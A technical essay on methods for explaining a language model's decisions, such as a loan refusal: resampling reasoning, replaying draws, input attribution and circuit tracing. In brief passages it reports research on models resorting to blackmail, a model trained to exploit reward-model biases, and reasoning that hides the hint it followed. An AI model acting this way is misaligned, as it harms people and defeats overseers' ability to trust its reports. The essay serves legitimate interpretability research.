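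$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S)\;\|\;p(A)\,\big]$$

where $T$ is the replacement, $A'$ the final answer that follows it and $A$ the final answer when $S$ stays. The measure is zero when the two sets of answers have the same distribution and grows as they diverge. If a sentence moved the split between refusal and approval from 50:50 to 80:20, it would score 0.22.

Sentences that set out a plan or backtracked from an earlier step scored higher than sentences that did calculations. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first calculated 20, from five digits of four bits each, which is wrong because the leading zero doesn't count. Over sentences 6 to 12, the share of continuations that reached the right answer fell steadily. It rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model planned to convert the number to decimal first.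 The calculation that produced the right answer, 19, came much later, when it was already almost inevitable.

A method that needs less computing is to cut the working short and make the model answer at once. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence and found that the answer of a small model, Qwen3-4B, changed at any stage in only 32% of cases. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average. These results don't establish when the model decided, because a forced answer may differ from the one the model would reach if it continued. In the hexadecimal problem, forcing an answer did not reveal the importance of sentence 13, because the model had made its plan but hadn't yet done the sum.

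Token probabilities can't replace reruns either. They show where the model could easily have written something else, but the alternative may have led to the same result. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) traces one long solution to a geometry problem. In the first quarter of the text, the estimated chance of a correct answer swung between 62% and 100%, and after that every test continuation reached the correct answer. Yet six of the ten places where the next token was most uncertain were in that later part, where only the wording was still open. Each estimate used 16 continuations. Sixteen successes out of 16 can't by themselves rule out a 15% failure rate, but a long run of such points makes that rate much less plausible.

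Sometimes no single sentence in a model's working determines its answer. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and picked 40 solutions that followed a wrong hint without mentioning it. They then deleted the hint from the question, kept the first few sentences of the working, and let the model continue from there 100 times. The more of the original working they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. In those cases, a developer looking for the sentence that caused the answer would have found dozens, each with a small effect.

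Deleting a sentence may also fail to remove its content, since the model often makes the same point again later. Macar and colleagues therefore resampled until the idea stayed out of the text, and counted the attempts this took. In scenarios where models resorted to blackmail, sentences that set out a plan had larger effects than other kinds by this measure, although all kinds had about equal effects in a simpler test.

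To study decisions about people, the same group had Qwen3-8B say whether to interview a job candidate, using eight prompts on which its answer varied from run to run. They generated 500 pieces of reasoning for each version of a résumé, continued each piece once from every sentence, and grouped sentences with similar meanings. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified pushed strongly towards "no". This design suits a lender well because it shows which considerations tend to move the decision across many runs, which one recorded run can't show. But it only works on prompts where the model's answer varies, so it can't be used on a form that produces a refusal every time.

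All of these methods restart the model by feeding the recorded text back in, which doesn't exactly restore the numbers the server held when the model first wrote that text. The server reads old text in large chunks but writes new text one token at a time, so it does the sums in a different order. Matteson looked at near-ties between tokens in solutions to school arithmetic problems, and compared how often the model succeeded after the token it picked with how often it succeeded after the runner-up. In the main test, with four continuations from each token, repeating the measurement from the saved state changed the verdict (helpful, harmful or neutral) in 15% of cases, while restarting from the text changed it in 34%.

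Most of those changes were to or from neutral, and averages over many tokens hardly moved. The rounding errors were small. Restarting from the text shifted the logarithm of a token's probability by less than 0.05 in nine cases out of ten, while "approve" led "refuse" by 0.4 in the loan example. Matteson tested three small models on one kind of problem, and declares an interest as the developer of a tool for saving model states. Even so, measuring twice before naming a token as the turning point takes little effort.

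### Replaying the same draw

As in the earlier loan example, the developer reuses the noise from the original draw to learn what an edit to the form would have done in this particular run.

Chatzi and colleagues tried this on a story with a sad ending, about a Captain Lyra who searches for a magical island. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and had the model continue from there. With new random numbers, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the old ones, it followed the original almost word for word until the captain sighted the island, but then she regained a lost love and the story ended happily. Since the random numbers were the same, the new name must have changed the ending.

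They also had a model generate census records and then switched each person's sex. Income stayed the same or fell for most men changed to women, and stayed the same or rose for most women changed to men. The median income of men and women in the original records was identical, so comparing the medians would have missed this effect.

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that replay with Gumbel noise always makes the original token more likely than it would be in a fresh run. This bias affected the edited form, which was still refused on replay even though fresh reruns would refuse the applicant only 40% of the time. A lender who reported only the replay would therefore lean towards telling people that a correction would have changed nothing. The lender should report both the replay result and the refusal rate from fresh reruns.

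*Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) makes the more basic objection that the Gumbel account rests mainly on practical convenience. It proposes treating the draw as chance within the causal model instead of assuming hidden noise that fixes the result. How much this matters depends on the software. SGLang's seeded mode does add Gumbel noise to the logits, so the Gumbel account describes how that system works. If a server draws its tokens another way and keeps no record, I see no good reason to prefer the Gumbel answer for an individual applicant.

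If the lender turns on greedy selection and the batch fix, and the system refuses the form 1,000 times out of 1,000, that rules out chance and server traffic as explanations for those refusals. The applicant still doesn't know whether the cause was his debts, his addresses or something else on the form. The classifier that relied on copyright tags would also have labeled the same picture a horse on every run. Resampling can show that the answer to the actress question went wrong at "Mia", but not why the network gave a high probability to someone born in the wrong year.

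## Finding which parts of the input mattered

Even if the system refuses the same loan form on every rerun, the developer still has to find out which entries led to the refusal. Input attribution methods score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The parts are entries such as income and debts on a loan form, pixels or patches in a photograph, and tokens in a language model's prompt.

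A developer can use three main kinds of methods: removing a part of the input to see what changes, measuring how quickly the output changes when a part is altered slightly, or averaging a part's effect over many combinations of the other parts. Because these methods measure different things, they can give the same part of the same input very different scores even when the arithmetic is correct.

### Removal, gradients and Shapley values

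Removal is the simplest. If $f(x)$ is the probability of "refuse" for form $x$, and $x_{-i}$ is the form without entry $i$, the score is

$$r_i = f(x) - f(x_{-i})$$

Removing one entry at a time from a form with 20 entries takes 21 runs, including one with the full form. The developer needs only the outputs, so removal also works on a supplier's model whose weights are secret. A popular related method, LIME, repeatedly deletes random sets of entries, records the outputs and fits a weighted sum to them. Each entry's weight in that sum is its score.

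Gradient methods use the same calculus as training, but apply it to the input instead of the weights. The gradient $\partial f/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the output rises as entry $i$ increases slightly. This gradient can be zero even for an entry that mattered a great deal. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, even though the output is 1 and would have been 0 at an input of 0.

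Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for "nothing there", and adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property known as completeness. In the flat example, the input now gets a score of 1, which is the whole change. A computer approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. Because no word lies halfway between "debts" and nothing, the line for text runs through the lists of numbers that the network uses to represent tokens.

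Shapley values come from economics, where they are a way to divide a shared cost. Starting from the baseline form, the developer puts in the applicant's entries one at a time and notes how much the output changes when entry $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that change over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\big]$$

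Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ entries, $S$ is the set already in place, and $f(S)$ is the output with only those entries in place. These scores are complete too. But 20 entries have more than a million combinations, so programs such as SHAP usually estimate the average from a sample.

### Equal scores, opposite logic

Suppose two entries on an applicant's form matter: three addresses in two years, and a job started last month. One network gives "refuse" a probability of 0.9 if the form has both entries and 0.1 otherwise. Another gives it 0.9 if the form has at least one of them and 0.1 if it has neither. This applicant's form has both, so both networks give 0.9.

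| | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Removal score | Score alone | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both needed | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 each | 0 each | 0.4 each |
| Either is enough | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 each | 0.8 each | 0.4 each |

In the first network, removing either entry lowers the probability to 0.1, so each scores 0.8 by removal. Adding either one alone to an empty form changes nothing. In the second network, removing either entry changes nothing, but adding either one alone to an empty form raises the probability by 0.8. The Shapley value averages an entry's effect over the two orders in which the entries can be added. In the first network, A adds 0 if it is added first and 0.8 if it is added second. In the second network, those figures are reversed, so A's Shapley value is 0.4 in both.

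With the first network, the applicant could avoid the refusal by correcting one entry, but with the second he would have to correct both. He could not tell from the Shapley values which situation he was in. Integrated gradients would not help either, because any method that divides the full 0.8 between the two entries and treats interchangeable entries alike must give each of them 0.4.

For two entries, the developer can settle the matter by running all four combinations and computing

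$$f(\text{both}) - f(\text{A only}) - f(\text{B only}) + f(\text{neither})$$

The result is 0.8 for the first network and −0.8 for the second. A positive number means the entries reinforce each other, and a negative number means they overlap.

The methods can also disagree when the inputs are not interchangeable. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of its two inputs, which are 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients attributes the whole output of 1 to the first input, because it is smaller and so determines the output. Shapley values attribute half to each. Removing one input at a time would give each a score of 1, since setting either to zero brings the output to zero. The researchers concede that it "seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

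The researchers who introduced integrated gradients tried to justify it by listing properties that any good method should have and arguing that theirs was the natural one to satisfy them. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that other researchers have since found counterexamples to claims that the method is unique. They offer four new lists of properties, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies within a class of methods. A developer who accepts one of those lists has a principled reason to use integrated gradients. But an applicant wants to know what would happen if he changed his form, and the lists only describe how the scores should behave.

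### Scoring one word of a prompt

Deleting a word from a prompt can leave a broken sentence, and the network may react to the damage. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, instead compare the probability of the response when the model knows a token with its probability when that token could have been anything:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(r \mid p)}{\sum_v \Pr(r \mid p_{\mu \to v})\,\Pr(v \mid p_{-\mu})}$$

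Here $r$ is the response, $p$ is the prompt and $\mu$ is the position of the token. The bottom line of the equation puts every token $v$ of the vocabulary in that position and weights each result by the model's probability for $v$ there, given the rest of the prompt. Language models only predict later tokens from earlier ones, so the method gets these weights from Bayes' rule. It multiplies the probability of $v$ given the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens given the earlier ones and $v$, then rescales the products to add up to one.

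Suppose the form reads "three addresses" and the model gives "refuse" a probability of 0.62. With "two" the probability would be 0.45, and with "one" it would be 0.31. Based on the rest of the form, the model assigns a probability of 60% to "one", 30% to "two" and 10% to "three". The denominator is the average probability of "refuse" weighted by these percentages, which is 0.6 × 0.31 + 0.3 × 0.45 + 0.1 × 0.62, or 0.383. The score is log(0.62/0.383), about 0.48, which means that knowing the word made the refusal 1.6 times as likely.

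A negative score means that other words in that position would have made the response more likely. A score near zero can mean either that the word is irrelevant or that the rest of the prompt already implies it. If the form also included "moved twice since 2024", the model would predict "three" almost with certainty, and the score would fall to nearly zero even though the address history still caused the refusal. The same problem arises in the network where either entry is enough.

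The calculation takes a lot of computation because the full sum needs a run for each token in the vocabulary, which has tens of thousands of tokens or more, at every position in the prompt. Shilpika and colleagues used a supercomputer's chips for models of at most 1.7 billion weights, and suggest that summing over only the most likely tokens would save time.

One of their cases shows how a score can lead to a useful test. They gave a small Llama model a short text about the Cassini space probe, labelled "Passage", and asked when the probe was launched. The model gave the right year, 1997, but in a garbled reply that drifted onto the subject of grammar. Part of the word "Passage" had a negative score, and the model's preferred replacement pointed to "Sentence". When they changed the label to "Sentence", the reply became more coherent, which confirmed that the label affected it. They also infer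 that the "Passage" format was rare in the training data, but the swap did not test this.

### Choices that change the answer

Every score depends on what the developer means by "absent". Suppose a network gives "refuse" a probability of 0.1 when an applicant has no debts, plus 0.02 for each thousand he owes. An applicant who owes 20,000 gets 0.5. His debts score +0.4 if the baseline is no debts, but −0.1 if it is an average applicant who owes 25,000. The developer could therefore correctly tell him that his debts hurt his application compared with having none, or that they helped it compared with owing the average amount.

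A blank income line isn't a neutral baseline if the lender refused most past applicants who left it empty. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture as the baseline for images and, for text, a row of zeros in place of each token's numbers. For a loan, a real approved applicant is often a more useful baseline, because somebody might ask why the lender refused this applicant and approved that one.

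The developer also has to decide which output to explain. In the earlier example, the logits were 2.0 for "approve", 1.6 for "refuse" and 0.2 for "refer". Suppose that without a certain note on the form, the logit for "refer" would have been 2.0 and the others the same. The note then raised the probability of "refuse" from 25.1% to 36.5%. It also raised the probability of "approve" in the same proportion, so the odds between the two did not change. The note therefore helps explain why the system refused the application instead of referring it, but not why it refused the application instead of approving it.

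When a developer scores how much each part of the input affected a whole letter, an instruction to write politely will get a high score because it affected the wording, even if it had no effect on the decision. The developer can score the effect on the word "refuse" alone, but if the model wrote out its reasoning first, that reasoning is now part of the input and will get much of the credit. An entry on the form may then get a low score even if it shaped every step of the reasoning. To measure that influence, the developer has to change the entry and have the model write its reasoning again, many times.

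All three families also feed the network inputs that nobody would submit. Removal can create a form with a mortgage and no address, and computing Shapley values mixes one applicant's entries with those of the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that a score may fall simply because the altered input is unlike anything in the training data. Replacing an entry with a plausible value reduces the problem, but the developer must then change linked entries together to avoid contradictions, such as a form that lists one address and two recent moves.

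### Checks that some methods failed

For photographs, developers usually display the scores as a saliency map, a copy of the picture in which the important pixels are bright. Many of these maps look convincing. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether the maps depended on the network at all. They replaced the learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and redrew the maps. A map that explains what the network learned should change completely.

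The maps from plain gradients changed when random numbers replaced the trained network's weights, as did those from GradCAM, which uses the last layers of an image network. But Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave almost the same map for the random network as for the trained one. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without learning.

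With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative scores stopped resembling the original almost at once. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline, so with a black baseline the input image remains visible in the result. Someone judging by eye could have mistaken this for a real explanation.

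In their other test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so a network could only memorise them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the network had used the digit's shape to recognise it.

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that every method that leaves gradients unmodified responded to random weights. Passing the test rules out only the worst failure, because a method can react to the weights and still mislead a developer about what would change the output.

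### Disagreement between methods

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used these tools at work, and 21 had met conflicting explanations of the same prediction. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. Explanations can conflict in this way when they use different baselines, as with the debts above.

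They then compared six methods on four datasets. One measure was rank agreement, the share of the top entries that two methods put in the same position. For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. The methods disagreed more on a set of 1,000 German loan applicants, with 20 entries each, than on COMPAS data, with seven entries each, perhaps because a longer list can be ordered in more ways.

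For images, how closely the methods agreed depended on whether they ranked patches or single pixels. LIME's rankings of patches had a correlation of 0.90 with those from a version of SHAP. When integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of several noisy copies of the image, ranked single pixels, the correlation was 0.001.

When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that either method is wrong, since the two may measure different things. But it lets a lender try several methods and pick the explanation he likes best.

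### What the scores cannot guarantee

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that part of the trouble is unavoidable. Under two assumptions, a developer who tries to infer a network's behaviour from attribution scores may do no better than by guessing at random. The first is that the method is complete and linear, as integrated gradients and SHAP are. Linear means that if a network is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. The second is that the networks can take almost any shape near one input while keeping their values elsewhere, which neural networks easily can.

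The debts example shows why. The first network's probability of refusal rose steadily from 0.1 at no debts to 0.5 at 20,000. A second network's might rise to 0.7 at 15,000 and fall back to 0.5 at 20,000. With no debts as the baseline, both methods score the applicant's debts at +0.4 in both networks, because they share out the difference between the probabilities at no debts and at 20,000. But if he pays off 2,000, his chance of refusal falls to 0.46 in the first network and rises to 0.58 in the second.

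The theorem concerns what can happen, and the scores may be a fair guide for many networks. But the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether his network is one of them. Plain gradients are not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover them, and they would show the opposite slopes here. But they still have the limitation described earlier, because they only describe how the network behaves very close to the form.

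Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly which question to answer, then running the network repeatedly on inputs altered to answer it. The question about paying off 2,000 needs only one extra run. Their experiments used tables and images, but the mathematics doesn't depend on the kind of data.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when entries are collinear, meaning that one can be predicted from another by a straight-line rule. They say the order of such a pair amounts to a coin flip. The paper is a preprint by independent researchers, though they checked their theorems with proof software. They propose averaging SHAP scores over several models, which may give a steadier picture of the data, but the average may not describe the one network the lender used.

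### Tests on language models

Evaluations from 2025 and 2026 on language models have not removed these doubts. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used attribution to compare the prompt words behind a model's answer with those behind its written explanation. For the same eight-billion-weight Llama model and the same questions, the average correlation between the two was 0.18 with LIME and 0.42 with a form of integrated gradients. Training models to improve the match under one method mostly did not improve it under another.

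They also had both methods rank five explanations for each of 10,880 questions. The methods chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and the overlap among their top three was about 0.6. Two random rankings of five items would also agree on the top item 20% of the time and would share, on average, 60% of their top three. If Admoni and colleagues measured overlap as the share of top-three explanations in common, the agreement is no better than chance, though they call it moderate.

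Shilpika and colleagues tested their probabilistic score on six models against five other methods, including LIME. One test replaced the highest-scoring prompt tokens and measured how far the probability of the response fell. Their score did better than the other methods or came close in most cases. They used only seven prompts, and a test that replaces tokens probably favours a score built on replacements.

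Heatmaps of prompt words are also hard to read. *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents a tool that draws these heatmaps by three methods and uses a second model to describe them in plain language. Eighteen computer science students gave the heatmap the lowest ease-of-use rating in the study. The tool's automatic checks confirmed between 87% and 92% of the claims in the descriptions, depending on the method. Those checks compared the descriptions with the heatmap, so a description could pass every check and still repeat the heatmap's errors about the model.

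None of these studies analysed a model with more than eight billion weights, and the leading commercial systems may behave differently.

### Attribution as a source of leads

Developers still have good reason to use these methods. A long prompt has thousands of tokens and a photograph has millions of pixels, too many to alter in every combination. A rough score can narrow them to a dozen candidates, each of which takes only a few runs to test. If a heatmap of the horse classifier highlights the corner with the copyright tag, the developer can erase the tag from horse pictures and paste it onto pictures of cars. If the classifier then stops recognizing the horses and labels the cars as horses, the developer has found the fault, even if the theory behind the heatmap is poor.

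Attribution can also help find leaked labels, where an input in the training data gives away the answer. Suppose a lender's old files include the date of the rejection letter, which staff filled in only after refusing someone. A network trained on those files could look extremely accurate but be useless for new applicants. Attribution would probably rank that date near the top, and blanking it on a few hundred old files would show whether the network's accuracy collapsed without it.

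An entry with a low score could still be a leak, because if two entries both leak the answer, removing only one of them may barely change the output. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues also applies to the search for spurious cues, so a complete and linear method is not guaranteed to find them. Attribution is therefore better for finding faults than for showing that a network has none.

For the refused applicant, a careful developer would proceed roughly as follows:

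1. Write down the comparison before computing any scores, for example "refuse" against "approve" for this form, with a similar approved applicant as the baseline. This stops anyone from choosing the baseline that gives the most convenient answer.
2. Compute the scores by removal and by at least one other method, then repeat the calculation with random weights if the weights are available. Discard any method whose scores hardly change.
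3. Treat every entry that ranks high under either method as a suspect. An entry with a removal score near zero and a large Shapley value probably has a backup elsewhere on the form.
4. Change each suspect to a realistic value, along with anything linked to it, and run the network again. Test likely pairs in all four combinations. If the model samples or writes out its reasoning, use enough reruns to tell the effect from chance.
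5. Change a few low-scoring entries as well. If they move the output as much as the suspects did, the scores were no help.
6. Try the successful change on other applications, and report the change and its effect in place of the score.

Whether such a report meets the lender's obligations to the applicant is a legal question. The report does not show what the network computed from the entries to reach its answer.

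## Tracing the computation inside the network

To learn what the network did with the three addresses on the loan form, the developer has to follow the calculation from the form to the logits. Researchers call this mechanistic interpretability. One of their main methods produces an attribution graph, a diagram of the internal steps that led to one token. The method requires the weights, so a lender that rents its model can't use it without the supplier's help.

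### Why the raw numbers explain so little

Most large language models are transformers. For each token of the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, known as the residual stream, and every layer adds to that list twice:

$$h' = h + \text{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{MLP}(h')$$

The attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a block of neurons, the network's basic units. After the last layer, the network multiplies each number in the final list by a corresponding fixed number for the token "refuse" and adds the products to get that token's logit.

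Because the layers only add to the list, the logit is a sum of contributions, apart from a rescaling step. In a model with 30 layers of 10,000 neurons each, 300,000 neurons would contribute to the logit for "refuse" at the final token alone. The developer could print the whole sum, but no single term would measure how much difference a neuron made. Deleting an early neuron would also change what the later neurons receive, and so change their contributions.

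Most neurons also respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Suppose a layer can pass on only two numbers, but the network needs to record three facts about an applicant: large debts, frequent moves and a new job. It can give each fact its own direction on a plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$\text{debts} = (1,\,0), \quad \text{moves} = (-0.5,\,0.87), \quad \text{job} = (-0.5,\,-0.87)$$

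A later layer can check for a fact by multiplying the two numbers it receives by that fact's pair, adding the products and replacing a negative result with 0. If the applicant has moved often but has neither large debts nor a new job, the check for moves gives 1 and the other two give 0. If he also has large debts, the two numbers become (0.5, 0.87), and the checks for debts and moves each give 0.5 instead of 1. This method works as long as few facts are present at once. But a developer who sees only that the first number is −0.5 can't tell whether it stands for frequent moves or a new job.

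### Building a readable substitute

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, get around superposition by training a second network to imitate the MLPs. Its units are called features. There are far more of them than there are neurons, and training keeps nearly all of them at zero for any given token, so each has a better chance of standing for one concept. A feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the imitated MLP output at that layer and all later ones:

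$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

$x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ lists how active each feature is, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the real MLP's output $y^{\ell}$. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Training lowers the sum of two penalties, one for the squared difference between $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ and $y^{\ell}$ and one for active features.

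The largest substitute, for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, had 30 million features, with an average of about 235 active on each token. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages that activate it most strongly and looks for what they have in common.

The imitation is imperfect. For Haiku, the normalised reconstruction error was 21.7%. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs at once in a smaller 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same in about half the cases, although they had left out easy prompts on which the model's confidence was above 80%.

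To study one prompt, they patch the substitute so that it matches the real model exactly on that prompt. They run the prompt through the real model, record where attention moved information, and add "error nodes" that supply whatever the features missed. With attention fixed, the influence of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

If a feature for Texas has an activity of 4 and its weight to a feature that promotes the word "Austin" is 0.5, it adds 2 to the second feature's input. The program calculates these influences between all the active features, the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. Together, these influences form the attribution graph.

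Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the program prunes the graph. It ignores the signs of the connections and rescales those entering each node so that they add up to one. It then scores every route from a node to the output by multiplying the strengths along the way, and adds up the routes:

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

For instance, a two-step route with strengths of 0.5 and 0.4 adds their product, 0.2, to a node's influence. Nodes with little influence by any route are removed. The default settings remove about nine in ten nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

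### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". It might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. Or it might have memorised a similar sentence in training, in which case it could have answered without identifying the state.

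In the graph, features for Dallas increased the activity of features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" increased the activity of features that make the model more likely to name a capital, which the researchers labelled "say a capital". The Texas and "say a capital" features then made "Austin" a more likely output, both directly and through "say Austin" features. The graph also contained a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so the model seems to have used this shortcut and the two-step route through Texas at the same time.

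The graph describes the substitute, so the researchers tested the graph by intervening in the real model. They had chosen their labels and groups before measuring any effects. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and the model output other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features became less active and the Texas features stayed much the same. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

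They then ran the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and noted which features stood for California. Back in the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". This is better evidence than the suppression tests because disrupting a network can easily stop it from giving the right answer, but this swap produced the particular wrong answer that the two-step account had predicted. When they tried replacements that were not American states, they sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly to change the answer.

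A developer could therefore truthfully say that the model represented Texas as an intermediate step in producing the answer "Austin", and that changing this step changed the answer. But it would be wrong to say that the model reached that answer only through this step.

The size of a connection can also be misleading. Lindsey and colleagues studied a version of the model that had been deliberately trained to indulge the known biases of reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One supposed bias favoured chocolate in recipes. When the researchers asked for the best ingredient for a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". In the graph, the features for reward-model biases contributed only weakly, less than features for ordinary recipe topics such as herbs. Yet when the researchers pushed the bias features below zero, the answer changed to "vegetables".

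A small contribution can decide a close choice. In the loan example, "approve" led "refuse" by 0.4, so removing a contribution of 0.5 to "approve" would put "refuse" ahead, even if a dozen other contributions were larger. The developer needs both the graph and the intervention to find out which contributions decided the outcome.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published examples from the successes, and they say that even those capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The estimate is rough and depends on the prompts they chose, so it isn't the probability that a graph would explain a given refusal.

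A loan decision may be hard to trace with this method. If the model chooses between "approve", "refuse" and "refer", the task resembles a multiple-choice question, and Ameisen and colleagues describe how their method fails on one. They asked Haiku when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph for the answer "B" led back to a feature that responds to tokens following "(b)". It didn't show how the model had picked out 1945 as correct, because the model did this through attention, which the method takes as given. Further experiments found three "correct answer" features that were crucial, but much of the explanation remained conjecture.

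Error nodes can also hide the reason for a model's choice. In one test, the researchers used scrambled spelling and random capitals to ask for malicious software, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal to its source.

The graph also lists only active features, although an output may depend on a feature that was inactive. Haiku has features that promote replies such as "I can't answer that", which are active by default until features for a familiar name suppress them. To explain why the model invented an answer, a developer has to find out why the "can't answer" features were off. The researchers found these features by comparing a prompt about Michael Jordan with one about the made-up "Michael Batkin". To explain why a system refused an applicant, a developer could likewise compare his form with that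 of a similar person whom the system approved.

Labels are another source of error. The researchers labelled features involved in two-digit addition from example texts alone, then found several mistakes when they checked each feature on every possible problem. A feature can also be narrower than its label suggests. They wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no single feature was active on all twelve. Grouping related features by hand helps, but it adds another human judgement.

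Most seriously, the substitute may reach the right output by a different calculation. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by comparing one feature's influence on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model. The rank correlation was 0.72 (1 would mean identical rankings). They also made identical changes to the internal states of the patched substitute and the real model. The effects pointed in similar directions one layer later, but the differences grew sharply over further layers. In their case studies, they usually tried an intervention at several layers and used the one with the largest effect. This makes it easier to confirm a prediction in broad terms than in detail.

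Each graph covers one token, so a 500-token refusal letter would need 500 graphs. Someone trained in the method usually needs an hour or two to work out the overall picture in one graph, and testing it takes longer. To choose which token to examine, the developer can use the reruns that locate the sentence where a refusal became likely.

The cause may lie earlier than that token. When Lindsey and colleagues asked for a rhyming couplet, Haiku wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break before it, and they influenced the words leading up to the rhyme. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model ended the line in "habit" instead. A developer who asked why the model chose a word in the middle of the line might find that it prepared for a word not yet written. The researchers found such features in only about half the poems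 they examined.

### Whether there is one right account

Even if a graph passes every test, another account with different internal steps might pass the same tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues looked for such alternatives in networks small enough to search exhaustively (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025).

Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. People can describe XOR in several ways, such as "at least one, but not both" or "the first without the second, or the second without the first". The researchers ran every possible part of the network, called a circuit, by itself and found 85 that always gave the right output. They then listed the logic gates each circuit's neurons could stand for and found an average of 536 consistent readings per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

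They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for places in the network that matched. A perfect match meant that changing a step in the algorithm and changing the corresponding neurons always had the same effect on the output. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of rival readings found by the first approach rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. Language models perform a vast number of tasks, so they may have fewer rival readings, but they are too large for anyone to check by enumerating the readings. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network than the logic-gate ones, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers.

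These counts somewhat overstate the problem. Many of the circuits may differ by only a connection or two, and a circuit that works when the rest of the network is removed may not be the one the intact network uses. But the researchers raise this second point themselves, because the field often judges a circuit by whether it reproduces the output.

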